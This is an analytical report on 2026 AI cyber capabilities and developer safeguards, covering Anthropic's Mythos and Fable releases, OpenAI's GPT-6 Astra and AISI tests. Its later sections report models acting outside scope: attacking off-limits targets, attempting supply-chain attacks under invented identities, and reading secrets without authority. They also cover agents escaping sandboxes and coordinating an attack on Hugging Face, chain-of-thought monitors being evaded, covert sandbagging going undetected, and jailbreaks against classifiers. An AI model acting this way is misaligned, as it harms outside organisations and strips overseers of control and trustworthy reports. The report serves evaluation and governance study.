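Several other conditions probably made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. The largest is that no security team, human or AI, investigated alerts or shut the intruder out. Endpoint protection ran automatically, but an agent could experiment for 15 hours without anyone responding. AISI had turned off Windows protections that rely on virtualisation, including Credential Guard, which protects stored credentials, because they did not work well inside the simulation. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

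A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems from their starting machine without first breaking into the outer ones. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI acknowledges that the models began from what security specialists call assumed compromise, although they still had no passwords. The perfect scores therefore cover only the later part of the intended attack. If an agent got through the outer machines half the time and always succeeded after that, it would complete only half of its attacks from outside. AISI plans to fix the fault and test future models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

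Zero Energy's goal was also narrow. It does not test whether an intruder who controls the research systems can find the valuable files and copy them out unnoticed, as a spy would, or cause damage, as a saboteur would. However, an intruder with an administrator's credential has usually done much of the hard work.

Other test conditions may have understated the models' abilities. AISI expects a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. It also turned off internet access, which kept the models from looking anything up. This was a sensible precaution in a year when agents under evaluation broke into real organisations. An attacker targeting a real company can also trick an employee or look for a forgotten server with a well-known flaw, but the test network had no real users or neglected old machines.

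The network's small size left fewer places where a route might exist, but also less for the agent to search. The effect of leaving out cloud services is also unclear, since most companies now rely on them to manage accounts and security. A typical network might therefore be harder or easier for these models than Zero Energy.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable as a description of the models' ability on this network, because better elicitation could only raise their measured performance. But the findings don't establish a minimum success rate against hardened companies in general, because the missing defenders, the disabled protections and the router fault all made success easier in the test.

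Irregular's tests in September give further reason for caution. GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. This is compatible with the Zero Energy result if "hardened" covers different levels of protection, and Zero Energy lacked some protections. On Irregular's separate tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. The two models were therefore almost level at a skill attackers need on monitored networks, although they were far apart on Zero Energy, where nobody was watching for intruders.

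### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, responded the same day in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He called the result a significant step up in capability, but said it did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team.

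Haigh was less reassuring about ordinary organisations. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He takes the artificial network seriously because Zero Energy may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. This is an expert judgement, as nobody has run the test on those company networks, and Haigh doesn't say what share of them might be vulnerable. It is still plausible, because a company without overnight security staff has the same gap as Zero Energy for several hours a day.

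Haigh expects that defenders could detect such attacks but warns, according to Diario TI, that detection helps only if they react in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took control of the research systems in less than five and a half hours, so an attack at that pace could finish overnight.

He also expects open-weight models to reach similar capability during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they lag the leading models by four to six months. Any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is therefore probably out of date. The NCSC advises organisations to remove unnecessary connections to the internet, fix vulnerabilities in exposed systems within hours, and replace or disconnect old systems that they can't update or monitor. It also advises them to protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups, monitor continuously, and practise isolating and restoring compromised systems.

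Haigh acknowledges that this advice is not new, but says it is now more urgent. Fixing known vulnerabilities quickly would remove many of the easiest ways in, but it may not stop an agent that can devise its own techniques, as the Astra models did. A company facing such an agent depends more on detecting the intrusion and isolating the affected machines. AISI has not yet published a test that includes these defences.

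## Claude Mythos: a release restricted because of its cyber capabilities

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Selected companies would use it to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers got a model as capable. Two months later, Anthropic made a successor generally available, with misuse classifiers as a safeguard.

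### What Anthropic's tests found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another vulnerability was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it.

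The model's ability to exploit flaws worried Anthropic more than its ability to find them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a primary reason for the limited release was that Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities into working exploits and combine these into complete attack chains. In April no public test was hard enough to measure this skill, so Anthropic had to judge it by having the model look for new flaws and build exploits for them. Harder tests became available over the following weeks.

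| Test | Targets | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code | Full control of V8 through 21 of the flaws | None for any other model with the same scaffold |
| ExploitGym | 898 repaired flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source software | 157 successful exploits | 15 for Claude Opus 4.6 |
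| SCONE-bench | 12 smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency) with flaws reported in 2026 | $35 million taken in simulation | About $20 million for the next best model tested |

The ExploitGym figures come from runs with some protections switched off and a limit of two hours per flaw. ExploitBench left on an important protection, a barrier meant to confine a break-in to one part of the browser's memory. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but ExploitBench's creators checked the results and the records of the runs. The smart-contract total depends heavily on a few contracts that most of the other models could not exploit.

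ExploitBench gave each model the vulnerable program and the patch for it. Real attackers are in the same position after a software maker publishes a patch, when many users haven't installed it yet. Mythos Preview's results therefore suggest that the period between a patch's release and its installation is becoming more dangerous. An effort to patch thousands of flaws will also create many such periods.

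### Early access for defenders

Anthropic named the defensive programme Project Glasswing. It started with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By June about 150 organisations had received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It expected participants to search their own code and open-source code for vulnerabilities, test finished programs without seeing their source code, and try to break into their own systems.

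Giving the model to large software makers spreads the benefit widely. A repair to Linux or a browser protects everyone who installs it, including a hospital that never had access to Mythos. But such a repair doesn't protect a program written only for that hospital, or a machine that nobody updates.

The work's effect on people's safety is harder to judge, because it depends on repairs rather than discoveries. The OpenBSD and video software flaws had been repaired by the time of the announcement. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a text that does not reveal the text. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the company already had them in April. Until then, outsiders can't judge how serious the flaws are.

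Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that each round of work with Claude models in 2026 left fewer and subtler bugs, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Yet the November version of Mythos roughly doubled its predecessor's results on Mozilla's measures of vulnerability discovery. Code that one model has searched thoroughly may still contain flaws that the next one can find, so defenders need early access to each new generation of models.

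Restricting access also requires keeping unauthorised users out. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on Anthropic, says that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. Giving access to 150 organisations creates many accounts to protect, and vetting the organisations carefully does not stop someone from stealing a password.

### One model under two names

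Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had refused to release Mythos publicly until it had safeguards to control the most dangerous capabilities. On 9 June, Anthropic judged that it had those safeguards. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had the full safeguards and was available to anyone. Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and was available only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government.

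If Fable 5's safeguards flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Users whose harmless requests are flagged still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. False alarms therefore do less harm, which lets Anthropic use stricter classifiers. Anthropic said the classifiers were deliberately cautious and intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Soon afterwards, someone found a jailbreak, the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic's two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, became unavailable. They were back by 1 July, with a new classifier in Fable 5 that blocks the jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

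Anthropic released a fix 22 days after launch. That is within the month allowed in Clymer and colleagues' example safety case, but slow compared with an automated attack. The withdrawal also cut off legitimate users.

### What classifiers and vetting have to prove

After the April results, Anthropic could not argue that its model was unable to help a serious attacker. It had to justify selling Fable 5 on the grounds that the classifiers would stop attackers, and Mythos 5 on the grounds that vetting would keep them out.

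How much protection a 99% block rate gives depends on what happens after a block. If an attacker needs 20 harmful answers and one request in a hundred gets through, the attacker has to make about 2,000 requests. A person would probably give up, but a program could send them all in an afternoon unless Anthropic noticed the pattern and banned the account. The figure also covers only a technique that Anthropic already knew about. The time a skilled red team needs to find the next one would be a more useful measure.

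Fable 5 refused every task in Kassianik and colleagues' test. This is some independent evidence that the classifiers stop straightforward requests, but little evidence of whether they stop disguised ones.

In November, Anthropic updated both models to version 5.2. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cyber blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which is plausible because most blocked requests are probably harmless. If the classifiers intervene in 5% of sessions and one session in a thousand is an attack, at least 98% of the interrupted sessions are harmless, and Anthropic could remove more than half of the blocks without letting more attacks through.

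However, the number of blocks would also fall if the classifiers had become worse at recognising attacks. To tell the difference, testers have to send harmful requests and count how many get past. AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before its release. Those tests help show what the model can do, but they are separate from trying to defeat the classifiers.

Users can also lie about what they are doing. In August, hackers used the coding agent Cursor to attack seven companies by telling it that a break-in was a simulation, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Fable's classifiers largely avoid this problem by blocking penetration testing and exploit writing for everyone. Security professionals who need these functions can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has had three levels of access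 since October. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar programme for biomedical research.

Anthropic's business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cyber programme, but only through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have been fixed. Because the product limits what customers can do with the model, Anthropic needs to know less about them.

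Restricting access to Mythos matters less if a widely available model is nearly as capable. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test measures how many of 1,829 published vulnerabilities a model can find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. Mediasat reports that Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more than Mythos 5.1, which puts the older version at about 78%. Without its safeguards, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, therefore did slightly better than the restricted Mythos 5.1. On Anthropic's other cyber evaluations, Opus 5.5 is roughly level with Mythos 5.2.

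Models may have seen some of these published vulnerabilities in training, so the scores could exaggerate how well they find new ones. But if the ranking is even roughly right, an attacker who can get past Opus 5.5's safeguards has little reason to seek access to Mythos. In that case, vetting Mythos users helps only to the extent that classifiers block attackers from misusing the models available without vetting.

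### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its own rules for deciding what protection a dangerous capability requires. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei later described the same month as the start of the company's voluntary delay in releasing Mythos.

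The policy seems to have had no formal threshold for cyber capability that could have forced Anthropic to restrict the model in April. The system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its safety tests, lists the cyber tests separately from those related to the policy. The threshold changes in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concern the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. In its April announcement, Anthropic justified the restriction by citing the model's abilities and the lack of safeguards, and did not mention the policy.

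Leaving the decision to judgement had an advantage in this case, because the public tests available in April were too easy and a threshold based on them could not have captured Mythos Preview's capabilities. But without a threshold, nobody outside the company can say when it should restrict a model or what it must achieve before lifting the restriction. Google's threshold also relies on judgement, but reaching it at least triggers a written safety case.

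### The holds and delays of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether anyone can use an AI system for a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. He announced that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were not good enough for more capable models. Separately, it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model.

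Some press coverage merged the two. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage about classifiers but applies the six weeks to the model's release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports them separately. Amodei described two further steps, which restrict how Anthropic uses its own models.

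| Step | What it applies to | Reason | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on general release | New frontier models | Misuse classifiers below the required standard | Until the classifiers improve |
| Limited internal use | One frontier model | More testing, monitoring and controls needed | During that work |
| Pretraining delay | The next frontier model | Security of the parameters, and alignment | From November to January, possibly longer |
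| Research waiting period | Each model that advances the frontier | To slow the use of AI to build better AI | 14 days after training |

The hold on release follows from the argument for selling Fable. If the case for release depends on the classifiers, a more capable model needs better classifiers, because each failure could do more damage. The existing models stayed on sale, and Fable 5.2 had come out three weeks before the essay.

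The pretraining delay also supports the same argument by addressing the risk of theft. Classifiers run alongside a model on the developer's servers, so someone who steals the model's parameters can run it without them. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and repaired more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, after already moving dozens. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay.

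Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* cites a footnote in which he said that smaller-scale work was continuing and would let Anthropic recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

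### Can anyone check a pause?

Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see when pretraining starts. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic is the only source for the plan and the delay, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is sufficient. The 14-day waiting period has the same problem, because it exempts work on security, alignment and safety, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies. The essay does not provide for anyone to check the company's records.

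Anthropic also had financial reasons to appear careful. It had gone public on 19 November, 11 days before the essay, and Tech Trenches notes that the company's earlier warnings often came close to a product launch or fundraising event. This is weak evidence that the timing was deliberate, as Tech Trenches partly concedes. Anthropic released so many models in 2026 that almost any date would have been close to a launch.

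The share prospectus is a better check on the pretraining delay. It disclosed on 26 October that Anthropic had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month to improve protection against theft, so the essay's news was at least five weeks old. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so this is good evidence that Anthropic did change its plans. It doesn't show whether the security work needed the extra time, or whether a shortage of computers would have delayed the training anyway.

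Embedded evaluators could answer some of these questions. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators get ongoing access similar to an employee's so they could check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Johnson reports that Anthropic has since brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

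With enough access, evaluators could compare the training schedule with the computers' activity logs to confirm that pretraining had not begun. They could also see which research jobs used a new model during its first 14 days. To assess the hold on release, they could test the old and new classifiers with the same harmful requests and report whether the new ones met a standard Anthropic had written beforehand. Without a written standard, they could confirm only that the classifiers had improved.

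METR has shown that outsiders can learn a lot from inside Anthropic. After a stay from August to October, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Tech Trenches, however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a full account of how classifiers fail would help attackers. But because of this secrecy, the public has to trust the evaluators' judgement, so the evaluators need to be free to say that Anthropic has broken a commitment.

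Amodei compares the embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, who work for an authority that can impose penalties, the evaluators are there because Anthropic agreed to let them in. Amodei does not think voluntary commitments are enough, and wants legislation to require both embedded evaluators and a longer waiting period.

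## GPT-6 Astra: release at OpenAI's highest cyber risk level

Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold when it restricted Mythos. OpenAI had published one in April 2025, and on 1 September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra had become the first model to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra, with limits on who could use its strongest cyber functions.

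### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI's ability to improve itself. It deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each kind of capability has a High level and a Critical level. These are the cyber rules:

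| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal |
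| During development | Security controls at the High standard, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
| Before release | Safeguards against misuse at the High standard | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |

The High and Critical levels are closer together than they look. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* explains that High includes models able to develop zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, so the difference depends on words such as "many" and "without human intervention". A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also finds it unclear how much assurance OpenAI's safeguards against misuse would have to provide.

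The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, decides, and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It must first establish that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google's framework also lets the company take competitors into account, but OpenAI's conditions at least stop it from lowering its safeguards to match those of the least careful company.

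### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag hacking test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. The company tightened the isolation of its test environments, encrypted the model's parameters and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

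OpenAI was already slowing some of its work because in July agents running on another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two causes led to several overlapping pauses.

| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Paused it for two weeks after the break-in |
| Largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Held it back until 28 August |
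| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | Paused it until it complied |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Was still holding them back on 1 September |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. These steps could stop an intrusion that takes many hours, but not one that does its damage in the first few minutes. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

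### The evidence for the designation

Public benchmarks were of limited use. On ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had gained full control through 21 of the 41 browser flaws, Astra got a perfect score even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra may have learned about these old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and exploited that instead.

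OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training cutoff. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, and used far fewer tokens. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks.

The best evidence comes from laboratory attacks on real software. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, along with ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Security experts supervised the work but were not allowed to contribute ideas. After 29 hours, Astra could break out of the browser and run commands on the computer. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to turn an ordinary user's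 access to the operating system into full control within 12 hours.

OpenAI informed the software's maintainers but has not named the products or described their configurations. Withholding these details is sensible while the flaws may still be unpatched, but it means outsiders can't judge how well protected the targets were.

Irregular's outside tests had more mixed results. On FrontierCyber, a set of challenges using real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

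OpenAI's framework allows it to judge the evidence as a whole, and it chose the more cautious reading. It could have argued that Astra was still at the High level, since a browser and an operating system are hardly "many" systems. AISI's Zero Energy tests supported the cautious reading three months later, when Astra took over a protected network after being told only the objective.

### Who can use the cyber functions

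OpenAI controls who can use Astra's advanced cyber functions, but the capability remains in the model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), ordinary users get a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI also uses misuse classifiers and later checks for abuse. The model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that look risky. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and defenders approved for a tier called Daybreak Blue were to get them next.

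OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders. Blue provides general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. A second tier, Daybreak Red, requires separate approval and offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity to people authorised to look for vulnerabilities and test exploits. Its first model was GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI introduced on 10 August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were complaining of frequent refusals at the time.

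In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks for cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for Sol. If attempts were independent, someone making ten would still have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra. OpenAI therefore has to rely heavily on classifiers and account checks. The threats it lists also include accounts stolen from approved users, and attackers who split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces across several accounts.

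Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the stricter safeguards may also stop work unrelated to security, especially when an agent runs for a long time. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent by another company's software stops.

The rollout began on 3 September with selected organisations. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get access over the following days.

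### Did OpenAI follow its own rules?

The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. These safeguards can include restricted access, refusals and monitoring. According to the system card, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership found the safeguards sufficient.

The development rule is harder to reconcile with what happened. It required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified a Critical standard. The framework gives detailed examples of safeguards only for the High level, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

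On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it would extend the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI used the 2025 threshold when it designated Astra two weeks later, and its announcement did not mention a new version or a published Critical standard. Some Astra training had continued throughout August, and the largest run had restarted four days before the designation.

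OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The halt applies only until the standard exists, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish that standard. In August OpenAI drew up stricter requirements for isolation, network access and monitoring, paused the work that fell short and restarted the large run once the requirements were in place. It also hadn't formally concluded that Astra was Critical until 1 September.

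The last point is weak, because the framework also requires additional safeguards for models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical. The rest of the defence depends on whether the August requirements amounted to a Critical standard. If they did, OpenAI followed the wording of the rule, although it wrote the standard when it already had the model and was waiting to release it. If they didn't, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra.

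Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI publishes only a summary of its Safeguards Report. It withholds the full report partly because the details could help attackers. Much like a safety case, the report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each and the remaining risk. OpenAI could publish the standard the safeguards had to meet, and the date it adopted that standard, without revealing how to defeat the safeguards.

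### Whether Astra stays within its task

In all the capability tests described so far, Astra was told to attack. OpenAI also needs to know whether Astra would attack systems that nobody asked it to touch.

OpenAI designed one test in response to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exploit-writing tasks. It took the hardest of these tasks and hid a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, where it was easier to reach but off limits. Other tests began just after an automatic reviewer had blocked a command, or after the model had met an access error or a policy restriction. OpenAI ran all these tests without its production safeguards.

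AISI tested how Astra behaves when a difficult cyber challenge appears to have internet access by accident and earlier attempts have failed. Other language models simulated the results of every action, so Astra could not reach a real system. In some runs, Astra tried to slip malicious code into open-source software unrelated to its task and invented identities to win the developers' trust.

In late September, The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reported AISI's results for a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. These results are in the last row of the table. The other figures are OpenAI's, measured at maximum reasoning effort.

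| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden flag | A substantial attack on the off-limits infrastructure | 55.4% | 0% |
| Blocked command | Repeating the command or getting round the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Access errors and policy restrictions | Looking for a way round the restriction | 64% | 19% |
| AISI's simulated internet | Completing an attack on an out-of-scope target | 6.3% | 29.2% |

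Astra did better than Sol on all of OpenAI's tests and much worse on AISI's. Nobody could have predicted this from the capability results, which showed only that Astra was the more skilful attacker. Good behaviour in one setting also did not reliably predict good behaviour in another.

Astra's greater skill may explain part of AISI's result, because the test counted completed attacks. If both models had started an attack in 30% of runs, and Astra had completed nearly all of its attacks and Sol one in five, their scores would have been close to those AISI found. In that case Astra would be no more likely than Sol to start an attack, but it would still be more dangerous.

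The instructions also make a large difference. The system card reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The first result is 12%, with a 95% interval of about 9–15%, so chance alone can't explain the gap between it and AISI's later figure of 29.2%. AISI may have used different scenarios or a different way of counting. Neither figure is a general rate of misbehaviour for Astra.

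Astra often considered whether an action was within its scope, then went ahead anyway. It frequently asked the user for permission, but in 27% of cases it proceeded after receiving only automated messages. It also often suspected that the environment was simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the result is much less worrying. AISI was still investigating this, and noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before attacking real targets.

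Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found references to being under evaluation in Astra's reasoning in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort. Apollo therefore considered low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence either way. Six days after the release, OpenAI similarly warned in an update to the system card that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

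A simulation of everyday work is more informative about ordinary use. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had each model produce the next turn. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one case, while investigating duplicate notifications, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. Flagged responses from Astra were rare, at about one in 1,600 tasks, but a large company could run that many tasks in a day.

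### A model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. Astra leaves less incriminating evidence in its chain of thought than Sol does and is much better at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI told Astra to hide certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes evaded the monitors. The monitors did far better when they could also see Astra's actions. With that access, they caught every successful attack that OpenAI had instructed Astra to make in the hidden-flag test.

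Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, was much harder to detect. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge and of programming, and to conceal this. Monitors with access only to its reasoning detected the sandbagging less than 11% of the time on the knowledge test and never on the programming test. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging.

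This doesn't weaken the Critical cyber rating, since a model can't produce a working exploit by underperforming. But OpenAI also concluded that Astra is below the Critical level in biology and the High level in self-improvement, and those conclusions depend on Astra having tried during the tests. There is no evidence that Astra sandbagged without being told to.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

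OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October but shelved it in September. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI stopped this release because of how the model behaved, although it had been willing to sell a model with Critical cyber capability a few weeks earlier.

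In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish test results for major deployments, but this doesn't cover models it decides not to deploy. This is unfortunate, because other developers could learn a lot from a model that failed. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the useful results would include how often it exceeded its scope, how serious the cases were and whether training had made it worse than its predecessor.

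OpenAI did release the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, to customers, and again rated it Critical. AISI's Zero Energy result is good evidence of the model's skill, but it can't show whether OpenAI fixed the problem that stopped GPT-6.1's release, because AISI had told the model to attack that network. Showing that would require GPT-6.2's results on the tests GPT-6.1 failed.

On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for vetted users. The company reported that the model went outside its authorised scope 0.07% of the time, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

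This is a large improvement for people whose job is to attack systems with permission. A penetration tester whose agent strays into another company's network may be breaking the law, and a model built for such work has few refusals to prevent this. But the 0.07% applies only to the situations OpenAI tested. In AISI's simulation, clearer instructions alone cut Astra's rate from 12% to 0.4%, so vague instructions could push GPT-6 Cyber's rate well above the published figure. Vetted users should therefore spell out which systems are off limits and block the agent's access to them.

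## Evaluations that attacked real systems

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to build its hidden-flag test for Astra. By the end of August, Anthropic and AISI had disclosed that models under test had also acted against other real organisations. Shevlane and colleagues had raised this danger in 2023.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI switched off its misuse classifiers to measure its models' full ability on ExploitGym's exploit-writing tasks. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block access to the internet and to other agents. All the sandboxes could download software packages through one internal service. OpenAI explains in its technical report that agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and used them to reach the internet.

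*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them discovered they could leave messages for one another through the shared service, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

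About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol, so the attack did not require an unusually large model.

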